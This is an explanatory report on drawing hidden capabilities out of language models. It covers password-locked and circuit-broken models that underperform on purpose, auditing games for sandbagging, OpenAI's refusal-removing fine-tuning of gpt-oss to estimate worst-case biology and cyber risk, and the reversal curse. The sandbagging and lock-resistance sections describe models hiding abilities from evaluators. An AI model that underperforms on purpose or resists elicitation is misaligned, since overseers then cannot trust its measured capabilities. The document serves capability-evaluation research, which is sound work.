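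The poor answers came from a much weaker model, so without the password a locked model's answers looked like a weak model's real attempts. For MMLU, the general knowledge test, Mistral-7B learned to answer correctly when given the password and to imitate the older, weaker Pythia-7B otherwise. In 80% of the examples with poor answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one instead of reacting to any odd sentence. The MMLU prompts also included one correctly answered question, which trained the locked model to do badly even after seeing a right answer.

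The researchers used 40% of each task's questions for locking, 30% for elicitation and 20% for testing. The demonstrations (example questions with good answers) therefore used different questions from the test.

### Coding and mathematics

Three of the four main tasks required long written answers: solving programming problems, competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and explaining a bug in code. On these tasks, supervised fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four.

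The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below their own scores with the password, and extra demonstrations didn't close the gap. On the bug explanations, even training on the reference answers left a large gap, which disappeared when the demonstrations came from the model that had supplied the good answers for locking. Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that a low score after that kind of training is weaker evidence that an ability is missing.

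### Knowledge questions

MMLU, the only question-answering task in the study, needed far more demonstrations than the other tasks. It took a few hundred to recover most of the hidden score. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the experiments, Krasheninnikov (2024) explained that a multiple-choice demonstration gives the model only one token to learn from. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information, whereas a worked solution shows in detail how a capable model responds. Short answers are also easier to memorise, so the model can fit them without changing how it answers other questions.

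If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on only ten four-option questions and its score barely changes, the model may still know the answers.

Greenblatt and colleagues also checked whether demonstrations from one field unlocked others. They sorted MMLU into four groups (science and technology; biology, medicine and psychology; law and business; and everything else) and fine-tuned on 512 questions from one group at a time. Scores on the other groups usually recovered about as well as after training on all four, although the results varied by group. Giving each group its own password made little difference to this transfer, but the locks worked less well, as models scored higher without the password and lower with it.

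The transfer resembles what Deeb and Roger found when they retrained unlearned models on some facts and tested them on others. Here, the score with the password shows directly that the locked model could answer questions in the other fields. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that "give the right answer" is more salient to the model than "give the right answer in biology", even when the training is meant to separate the two.

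### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Evaluators who can't write good answers can sometimes still recognise them, which is enough for reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several versions of reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and bug explanations, but reported no results from it on MMLU.

One version, expert iteration, worked in rounds. In each round, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its best 64 answers before the next round. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and bug explanations, provided the locked model's answers were good enough to start with. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. When the locked model imitated random text, reinforcement learning failed.

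Reinforcement learning depends on the model producing some good answers by chance. If the model is right 2% of the time, a round of 640 attempts yields about 13 correct answers to learn from. If it is right once in 100,000 attempts, all 50 rounds together would yield about 0.3 correct answers on average. Fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations first often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps.

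A four-option test would rarely have this problem, since random guessing is right a quarter of the time. But rewarding lucky guesses as well as remembered facts would make the training signal noisier. Without an MMLU experiment, it is unclear how well reinforcement learning recovers hidden facts.

### Would naturally hidden knowledge come back as easily?

Greenblatt and colleagues list several differences between their models and natural cases, most of which suggest that natural cases would be harder. The locked models had been trained to give good answers after the password, which probably kept those answers easy to elicit. A model never trained to give such answers might need many more demonstrations. It might also explore too little for reinforcement learning to find anything to reward, whereas even the poor answers in these experiments came from models trained to imitate better ones.

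How a model acquires the lock also affects how easily it can be unlocked. In a small experiment, the researchers trained models with 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some had the lock from the start of training, while others learned the task first and were then fine-tuned to add the lock. Models locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock. This fits Deeb and Roger's suspicion that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, although the models were tiny and stored no facts about the world.

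In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt note that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, which could make their hidden abilities easier to bring out. Ordinary models are also not trained to do badly after seeing correct answers, as the MMLU-locked model was, so simpler methods may be enough to correct their natural failures.

The comparison is closest for knowledge that later training has suppressed. Five examples were enough for unlearned versions of Zephyr to recover, though nobody had trained them to respond to a password, so rapid recovery isn't limited to artificial locks. The comparison is weaker for facts that a model fails to recall because the question lacks the right cue. A password lock has a single condition that fine-tuning can disable for every question, while each fact may need its own cue. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative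 about accidental failures than about intentional underperformance.

### Harder locks and conflicting results

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a version designed to be more resistant through circuit breaking, which trains a model's activations, not only its answers, to differ when the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could elicit hidden abilities in that study, but only fine-tuning worked on code. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, failed.

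Le and colleagues then built eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school science questions, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap. But these locks may have been unusually easy to undo, because the researchers had trained the models to give wrong answers. The gap for the largest model was 98 points, so it scored at most 2% without the password. A model can score that far below chance on a multiple-choice test only if it can usually identify the right answer and avoid it. An evaluator would notice such a score immediately, but could mistake the effect of a lock that imitates a weaker model for ordinary ignorance.

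Le and colleagues also devised a form of steering that matched fine-tuning on these models. At a few chosen layers, it replaces one component of the activations:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t·v

In this formula, h is the activations, v is the direction that separates the locked state from the unlocked one, and t is the model's average position along that direction when unlocked. The edit recovered 97% to 102% of the gap on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. It is the same for every question, so it could not have supplied the answers. A direction estimated from grade-school science also unlocked knowledge of hazardous biology.

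It is more limited as a practical tool, because the researchers estimated v and t by running the model with its password. A version that never used the password recovered only about 28%.

Circuit breaking was much harder to overcome. On the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. Yet with the password the model scored within four points of the original, so it still had the ability. An evaluator relying on these methods would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

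The scoring method could hide the failure. On a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues compared answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers lowered the recovery to 35%.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods on the models from *The Elicitation Game*, and fine-tuning performed much worse. The table shows each model's accuracy after elicitation.

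| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
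| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Niyigaba and colleagues developed the last method themselves. It identifies attention heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms, then trains a small adjustment to only those heads.

On the ordinary password-locked models, two simple prompting methods beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin. This is an exception to Che and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning almost always did at least as well as the best prompt. The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments on other models, and if they used as few here, the poor result is consistent with the finding that MMLU needed hundreds. The result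 on the circuit-broken base model is harder to explain, since fine-tuning all its weights worked about twice as well as it did on the password-locked models, which were supposedly easier to unlock.

Small sets of demonstrations also make the outcome unpredictable. In one of the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which had instructions to underperform, on four demonstrations in five separate runs. Its WMDP scores averaged 54.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points, so a single run could easily have made the model seem to know much less than it did.

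### When the gain is larger than what was hidden

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested elicitation on models designed to resist it. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations locked two copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a blue team tried to distinguish them from three unlocked models. One locked model, Cedar, imitated an eight-billion-parameter model on almost everything. The other, Oak, underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges that required tools.

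Prompting did not help with Cedar, whose scores rose less than those of some unlocked models. But fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from a task restored its full performance on that task, including on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed far more demonstrations for MMLU, probably because the GPQA demonstration included written reasoning, which gives the model much more to learn from than an answer letter.

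Transfer between tasks depended on how broad the lock was. Training Cedar on one GPQA answer also raised its score on the cybersecurity challenges by 17 points. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its cybersecurity score. An evaluator therefore can't assume that training on demonstrations from a harmless subject will reveal a model's hidden knowledge of a dangerous one.

The size of a gain was also a poor measure of how much of a model's ability had been hidden. A demonstration from the cybersecurity challenges raised Oak's score there by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Baobab, an unlocked model, gained 10 points on GPQA. Some of these gains may come from choosing the best of many passes through the training example, and some from better use of abilities that nobody had suppressed. The password score is therefore a minimum for what a model can do, and elicitation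 can raise scores above it without recovering more of what the lock hid.

Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on examples of the test task itself, because it removed the underperformance in both locked models even when it couldn't identify them as locked. They could not estimate how often it would fail, because they had so few models and all the locked ones were derived from Llama. It is a separate question whether such training can also set an upper limit on a model's knowledge, as OpenAI hoped for gpt-oss.

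## Fine-tuning gpt-oss to find the upper limit of its hazardous knowledge

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as two open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. An attacker could fine-tune away the refusals, and OpenAI could not withdraw the weights afterwards. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before the release to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which is also a good test of whether fine-tuning can set an upper limit on what a model knows.

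### Why a score after fine-tuning might be an upper limit

A model that scores poorly under ordinary prompting may be refusing, misusing the answer format or giving the right answer too low a probability. Supervised fine-tuning can correct each of these. If the score stays low after fine-tuning, it is more likely that the model lacks the knowledge.

A low score is stronger evidence of ignorance after fine-tuning than after prompting. To use made-up numbers, suppose prompting fails to expose hidden knowledge in 60% of the models that have it, fine-tuning fails in 10%, and ignorant models always score low. An evaluator who starts with even odds that a model is ignorant should raise that probability to 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 63%, if the score stays low after prompting, and to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%, if it stays low after fine-tuning.

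That is stronger evidence of ignorance, but an upper limit requires more. In points on the test,

score after fine-tuning = stored knowledge − knowledge that training failed to bring out + knowledge that training taught

The score after fine-tuning is an upper limit on the model's original knowledge only if fine-tuning added at least as much knowledge as it failed to draw out. Suppose a model has enough stored knowledge to score 70%. If fine-tuning fails to draw out 20 points of that and adds 5 points of new knowledge, the model scores 55%, and the supposed limit is 15 points too low.

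Training reveals nearly all of a model's hidden knowledge only if it can undo whatever is hiding it. It usually can, as it did with the unlearned versions of Zephyr, but it failed on the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built.

Fine-tuning also requires enough good examples. Password-locked models had to be trained on hundreds of four-option questions, and training them on demonstrations from a weak model left much of their ability hidden. An evaluator may struggle to find hundreds of reliable answers in a specialised and dangerous subject.

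For fine-tuning to reveal hidden knowledge, training on some questions must unlock the answers to others, because training on the test questions would teach the model the answers. This worked for facts that unlearning had suppressed together, but not for Oak, the locked model whose cybersecurity score did not improve after training on other tasks. It may also fail for facts that each need their own cue.

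It is less damaging if training teaches the model some of the tested facts. The estimated upper limit is then too high but still valid, and a score that stays low despite this help is even better evidence of ignorance. If the score rises, however, an evaluator may credit the model with knowledge it lacked before training.

### The versions OpenAI trained

A low biology score from gpt-oss could have reflected a real lack of knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and had cut several other biology datasets roughly in half.

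Wallace and colleagues started with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it mainly with reinforcement learning. They tried SFT only in cybersecurity, so their biology results test the upper-limit argument for fine-tuning in general, not for SFT in particular. Reinforcement learning requires a model that sometimes gives good answers. This was not a serious obstacle because gpt-oss already did so on most of the tests.

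OpenAI first trained a version of gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning it kept its score on GPQA.

OpenAI trained the biology version further on specialised data and on using a web browser. The data included internal material, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find, and public question sets such as the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. During tests with the browser, OpenAI blocked websites that could reveal the answers. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI also used a classifier to check for cheating on several tests, and staff reviewed every case it flagged.

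The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles whose solution is a hidden string. It could use a terminal and a browser.

The experiment simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used the model's highest reasoning setting throughout.

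### Scores before and after

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of practical know-how that is obscure outside the field. Gryphon Free Response has long-answer questions about biological threats. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the error in a published laboratory protocol. TroubleshootingBench has the same task, but with protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not online.

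In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues present most of the scores as charts. An online summary of the paper lists them as numbers, which mostly agree with the comparisons in the paper's text.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-120b | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
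| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7% | 74.4% | 23.8% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6% | 66.6% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8% | 76.8% | 22.1% | 16.7% |
| Expert baseline | 80% | 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

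The last three are open-weight models from Chinese developers. OpenAI tested them without browsing or fine-tuning, and used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) when they refused to answer.

Sources differ on whether the fully trained gpt-oss outscored o3 on Tacit Knowledge, though a one-point difference means little either way. The paper's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead, but the table puts it one point behind. The model card also ranks o3 first, but its scores are for the release version instead of the near-final one, which may explain part of the disagreement.

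SecureBio ran four more tests. The summary includes no scores for the original gpt-oss, so the comparison starts from a version with refusals already removed. The virology set has 101 text-only questions.

| Model | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 42.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% | 42.0% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 38.2% | 54.2% | 48.5% | 49.6% |
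| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 36.4% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 47.9% |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | – | 49.0% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 26.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8% | 50.6% | 44.3% | 43.1% |

OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a web-research product apparently based on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what an open model could do with browsing. On the three tests for which o3 has a score, the fully trained gpt-oss averaged 50.1%, compared with 50.4% for o3 and 46.0% for Perplexity's product. But on virology, the fully trained gpt-oss did worse than the version trained only to stop refusing.

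### Refusals, browsing and extra training

Most of the improvement came on one test, Gryphon. The original model refused the questions and scored zero. Removing refusals raised its score to 62.5%, browsing then added 4.4 points, and the biology training added another 4.6. Removing refusals accounts for about 87% of the gain on this test (62.5 / 71.5), though the split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, since a model that still refused would have gained little from a browser.

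On the other three tests, removing refusals changed the scores by −4.0 to +0.7 points. The model had rarely refused those questions, so removing refusals could raise its scores very little.

Browsing helped most on Tacit Knowledge, where it added 8.4 points, and on World Class Biology, where it added 7.6. An attacker could use those gains, so an estimate of risk should include them. But they don't show that the model knew more than its default score indicated, because a model can look up facts it hasn't stored.

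Without browsing, gpt-oss didn't stand out from the three other open models. Once it stopped refusing, it scored lower than all three on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon, and clearly higher than all three only on TroubleshootingBench.

The biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points on OpenAI's own tests. On SecureBio's tests, it changed the scores by −1.8, −0.6, +0.3 and −1.7 points. OpenAI had chosen some of the training data to resemble its own tests, particularly ProtocolQA, so the training may have taught skills specific to those tests more than it brought out biology the model already knew. But the differences are too small to confirm this. A score near 25% has a standard error of about four points on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, and about six points on TroubleshootingBench, which has 52.

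None of the listed versions combined the biology training with a closed-book test. The experiment therefore estimates what an attacker could achieve with gpt-oss and a browser, which is what OpenAI wanted to find out. It doesn't give a separate upper limit for the knowledge in the weights.

Cybersecurity training made even less difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks. Browsing rarely helped, and the trained model didn't use it 74% of the time.

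Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model did not help, and the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added at most four points. If fine-tuning reveals the upper limit of what a model can do, these results suggest that the model lacked the ability, though not necessarily the knowledge. It often managed its time badly, mishandled tools or gave up too early, which are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks.

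### The conclusion about the High threshold

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines a High level for each kind of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, since at least one existing model came close to its scores on most tests.

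The model still knew a fair amount of biology. It scored more than three times the expert baseline on the Gryphon questions, and on Tacit Knowledge it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts. It fell short on the two protocol tests. The comparison with o3 also supported the decision, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

Outsiders cannot easily check how close gpt-oss came to the High level. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and asked for clear criteria for that level. OpenAI told METR that it had preregistered thresholds for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI described the final decision as a holistic judgement.

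### How the limit can be too low

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model. Their training sets were fairly small and covered the necessary skills unevenly, and their tools were basic. They also did not pretrain the model further on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, which might have added more knowledge than reinforcement learning could.

The simulated attacker could probably have afforded such pretraining. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, within the range of the attacker's budget. Finding the right documents might be harder than paying for the computation. Such pretraining would teach the model new facts, so it affects the estimate of risk more than the estimate of stored knowledge.

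OpenAI tested the effect of halving the biology data by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. After OpenAI removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models scored about the same on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little from extra biology data. But a fact that occurs in 100 documents still occurs in 50 after the cut, and a model may learn it either way. The comparison is much weaker evidence about facts that the filter had removed entirely.

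A developer can check whether the planned training is strong enough to reveal hidden knowledge by first trying it on a password-locked copy of the same model, which has been trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. If the copy still underperforms without the password, a low score from the original model after the same training is only weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. The copy should be locked on the subject being tested, because a lock that is easier to remove would make the method look better than it is.

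An evaluator can also check whether enough effort went into the training by repeating it with different data, settings and random starts, and reporting both the best score and the spread. If the score is still rising when the examples or the budget run out, it isn't an upper limit. The comparison should also include the strongest prompting methods, because they occasionally beat fine-tuning.

OpenAI made some of these checks. It had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, which did not improve scores on the two tests for which it reported results. It added the training data on faulty protocols after outside reviewers raised the issue. METR had submitted 17 recommendations, and by its own count OpenAI fully implemented five of the six most urgent ones.

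The review was narrow, though. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and its definition of an attacker excluded, for example, a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and then released the new weights.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying too heavily on safeguards that supposedly withstand fine-tuning.

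### How the limit can be too high

The biology training included WMDP questions, so a higher WMDP score afterwards would have been an almost meaningless measure of stored knowledge, and OpenAI did not use WMDP as a final test. The practice protocols posed a subtler problem because they trained the model on the same task as ProtocolQA, even if they didn't reveal its answers.

TroubleshootingBench partly controls for this. Experts wrote its protocols from their own laboratory work and substantially changed any that drew on a publication, so the answers should not have been in the training data or on the web. But the practice data had the same basic task, finding an error in a protocol.

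An evaluator can measure how much a training method teaches by applying it to a model that never learned the subject, such as one trained on filtered data. If that model gains six points, up to about six points of another model's gain could come from new learning or practice with the format. This works best if the two models are otherwise similar, since a more capable one may learn more from the same examples. Evaluators can also separate stored knowledge from new learning by training a model on some facts and testing it on independent ones.

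To control for browsing, every version needs to be run with and without it, because blocking websites that contain the answer key doesn't stop a model from reading a textbook.

Faulty tests can also raise the measured limit. An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, according to METR, and OpenAI had to correct it and retest all the models.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If fine-tuning fails to bring out ten points of stored knowledge but teaches ten points of new facts, the final score is right, but an evaluator can't detect either error from the score alone. Evaluators therefore need controls for both errors.

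### What official codes and company frameworks require

The European Union's main guidance on testing advanced models is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what realistic attackers could do. The chapter names fine-tuning as one suitable technique, along with prompt engineering, better tools and more computation at test time, but does not require fine-tuning in every test.

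The case for fine-tuning a model before testing it is strongest with open-weight models, because anyone can modify them, including a real attacker. OpenAI likewise argued in the gpt-oss model card that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to another that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

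OpenAI itself fine-tuned gpt-oss, and METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed its method. SecureBio also tested a fine-tuned version. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, not an upper limit. Its section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable mentions expert red-teaming and outside evaluations but not fine-tuning. The gpt-oss model card is less consistent, describing the biology tests as measuring "upper-bound capabilities" but the cybersecurity results as probably lower bounds.

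OpenAI also relied on the gpt-oss result for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of later models it fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. It did not repeat the study, reasoning that the original worst-case estimate still applied because the new training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data. That is sensible if the estimate was sound, but any error in it would also apply to the new models.

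### The case against routine use

Fine-tuning for the worst case requires computation, specialists to collect training data, people who know how to train the model well, and enough time before release to repeat failed runs. Outside evaluators often can't do it, because they don't have the weights.

Fine-tuning of this kind also creates the kind of model that the tests are supposed to guard against. OpenAI did not release its trained versions and described its methods only in general terms, but anyone who stole a copy would have a model with the refusals already removed. More capable models make this training more dangerous, but they also make it more valuable to know what the models can do.

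The case for testing with fine-tuning is weaker still for closed models. Attackers usually can't change the weights unless they steal them or the developer offers a fine-tuning service, so testing a helpful-only version and trying strong prompts may cover the realistic threats.

Removing refusals brought out most of gpt-oss's hidden performance, and the specialised training added less than five points on every biology test. These results suggest that a developer could test a version without refusals every time and save the specialised training for open-weight releases and models near a danger threshold. The routine should still include some light fine-tuning, because removing refusals alone would miss knowledge hidden by something else.

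## Facts that can be recalled in only one direction

A model can fail to recall a fact even when nobody has tried to suppress it. Suppose a model is trained on many statements that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, all with his name first. It may answer correctly when asked what Hawthorne composed, but fail when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model that has learned "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

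### Invented people and real celebrities

Hawthorne is one of the people GPT-4 invented for the experiment, so these facts could not have been in any model's pretraining data. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts written with the name first and 30 written with the description first, each in 30 wordings. They then asked the model about every fact in both orders, using new wordings. The table shows how often the largest model gave exactly the right answer.

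| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of the scoring, since it is harder to reproduce a description exactly than a name.

Even when a model answered wrongly, the correct name could have become more probable without becoming the most probable. To check, the researchers fine-tuned 12 models of four sizes and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. None of the differences was statistically significant, and in 11 of the 12 models the correct name was slightly less probable on average. In one copy of the largest model, both names had a typical probability of around one in 30,000. Each comparison covered only 30 facts, so it could have missed a small gain. But a gain that small would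 be of little use, because even if sampling thousands of answers eventually produced the correct name, it would produce each wrong one about as often.

Berglund and colleagues could not get the models to generalise to the reverse order, even after they varied the training settings, enlarged the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, and added facts about other people in both orders so that the model could learn the pattern. Yet models easily reverse a fact when the sentence is in the prompt, so they can recognise that the original and reversed statements are equivalent.

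The researchers also looked for the effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they supplied the parent's name and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded on only 33% of those pairs, even though it needed just one correct answer in ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not identify her son when given her name.

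The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have refused to give information about private individuals. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-1 models, which had no refusal training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why next-token training works in one direction

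For a text in which A comes before B, pretraining raises

log P(A) + log P(B | A)

The reversed question depends on P(A | B), which does not appear in this expression. The rules of probability do connect the two:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

Next-token training doesn't force a model's predictions to obey this rule, which would make learning one direction teach the other. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem, in which a model learns to predict a text in one order but can't predict the same text in another. A model that has memorised a list of footballers, each name followed by that player's details, may be unable to name a player with a given nationality and position.

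Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, show how the asymmetry arises in a very simple model. Its weights form a grid with a separate score for each ordered pair of tokens. Training on "A B" raises the score for B coming after A, but not the score for A coming after B. The researchers also prove that a slightly more general version can fit its training data almost perfectly while the reversed prediction stays poor, even if it has seen every other pair in both orders. Large models share weights between facts, so the two directions are not fully independent, but the link was still weak in their experiments with multi-layer transformers.

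The best evidence that the training objective is responsible comes from an experiment that changed the objective but kept the same model. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned two sizes of GLM, which supports two kinds of training, on facts about the invented people. Both sizes scored 0% on reversed questions after training with next-token prediction. They scored 88% and 74% after training with blank infilling, which hides a stretch of text and trains the model to restore it from the words on both sides.

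Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, found that small models trained from scratch on invented families learned that "father" and "son" describe the same relationship from opposite ends, which ruled out ignorance of this as the reason for their reversal failures. The text might state that A was the father of B without ever calling B the son of A. When asked for the son of A, the best models still answered B more than 95% of the time. That question keeps the names in their original order, and accuracy dropped sharply only when the order changed too. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) similarly found that the order of the names mattered far more than the choice of relationship word.

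### What reverse training changes

If a model has never been trained to predict A from B, one remedy is to train it to do so. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once normally and once backwards. Reversing the order of all the words is a poor method, because the model learns to produce "Hawthorne Uriah". Their better methods reverse the order of chunks of text but keep the words within each chunk in order. One detects names and leaves them intact, so that "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" becomes "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne". Another cuts the text into chunks of random length, at different places each time.

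On reversed questions about the invented people's names, a model with seven billion parameters originally scored 0%. Its score rose to 90% when the method kept names intact and to 99% when it used random chunks. Recalling descriptions was harder, with random chunks raising the score from 4% to 70%. Keeping only names intact barely helped there, presumably because the method still scrambled the descriptions.

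The backward copies included the tested facts, so reverse training taught the model to produce each name after its description. This prevents or repairs the asymmetry, but the gains are not headroom, because a high score after the training doesn't show that the model could have answered before it.

The new ability can also be narrow. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. After reverse training, the models could recall the full name from all the other details about 99% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. In a backward biography the name comes after all the details, so the models were trained to predict it from all of them together. Kitouni and colleagues instead hid random amounts of each biography, sometimes leaving very few details visible, and their model recovered 68% of names from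 birth dates. They used a smaller set of 10,000 people, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, both results suggest that a model learns to recall a fact from the kind of context in which it had to predict it.

### Multiple-choice questions change the result

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how far this kind of learning generalises. They taught six chat models the same invented facts, then tested the models with free-text questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The free-text scores measure word overlap with the right answer, and the ranges cover all six models.

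| Order in training | Question asks for | Free text | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

When the training facts gave the name before the description, the reversal curse almost disappeared in multiple choice. The models could hardly ever produce the name from a description, but they picked it from four names about as reliably as they picked the description for a name. Recognising a familiar name wouldn't have helped, because the wrong options came from the same training set.

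Once the four names are in the prompt, a model can recall what it knows about each and choose the one that fits, using the fact only in the direction it learned. This is enough to explain the result, but Lin and colleagues go further and take the result as evidence that the models understood the two statements to be equivalent and lacked only the ability to recall backwards. Their follow-up supports the simpler explanation, because models told to write down the most relevant fact before choosing usually started with a name, even if the question had given only a description.

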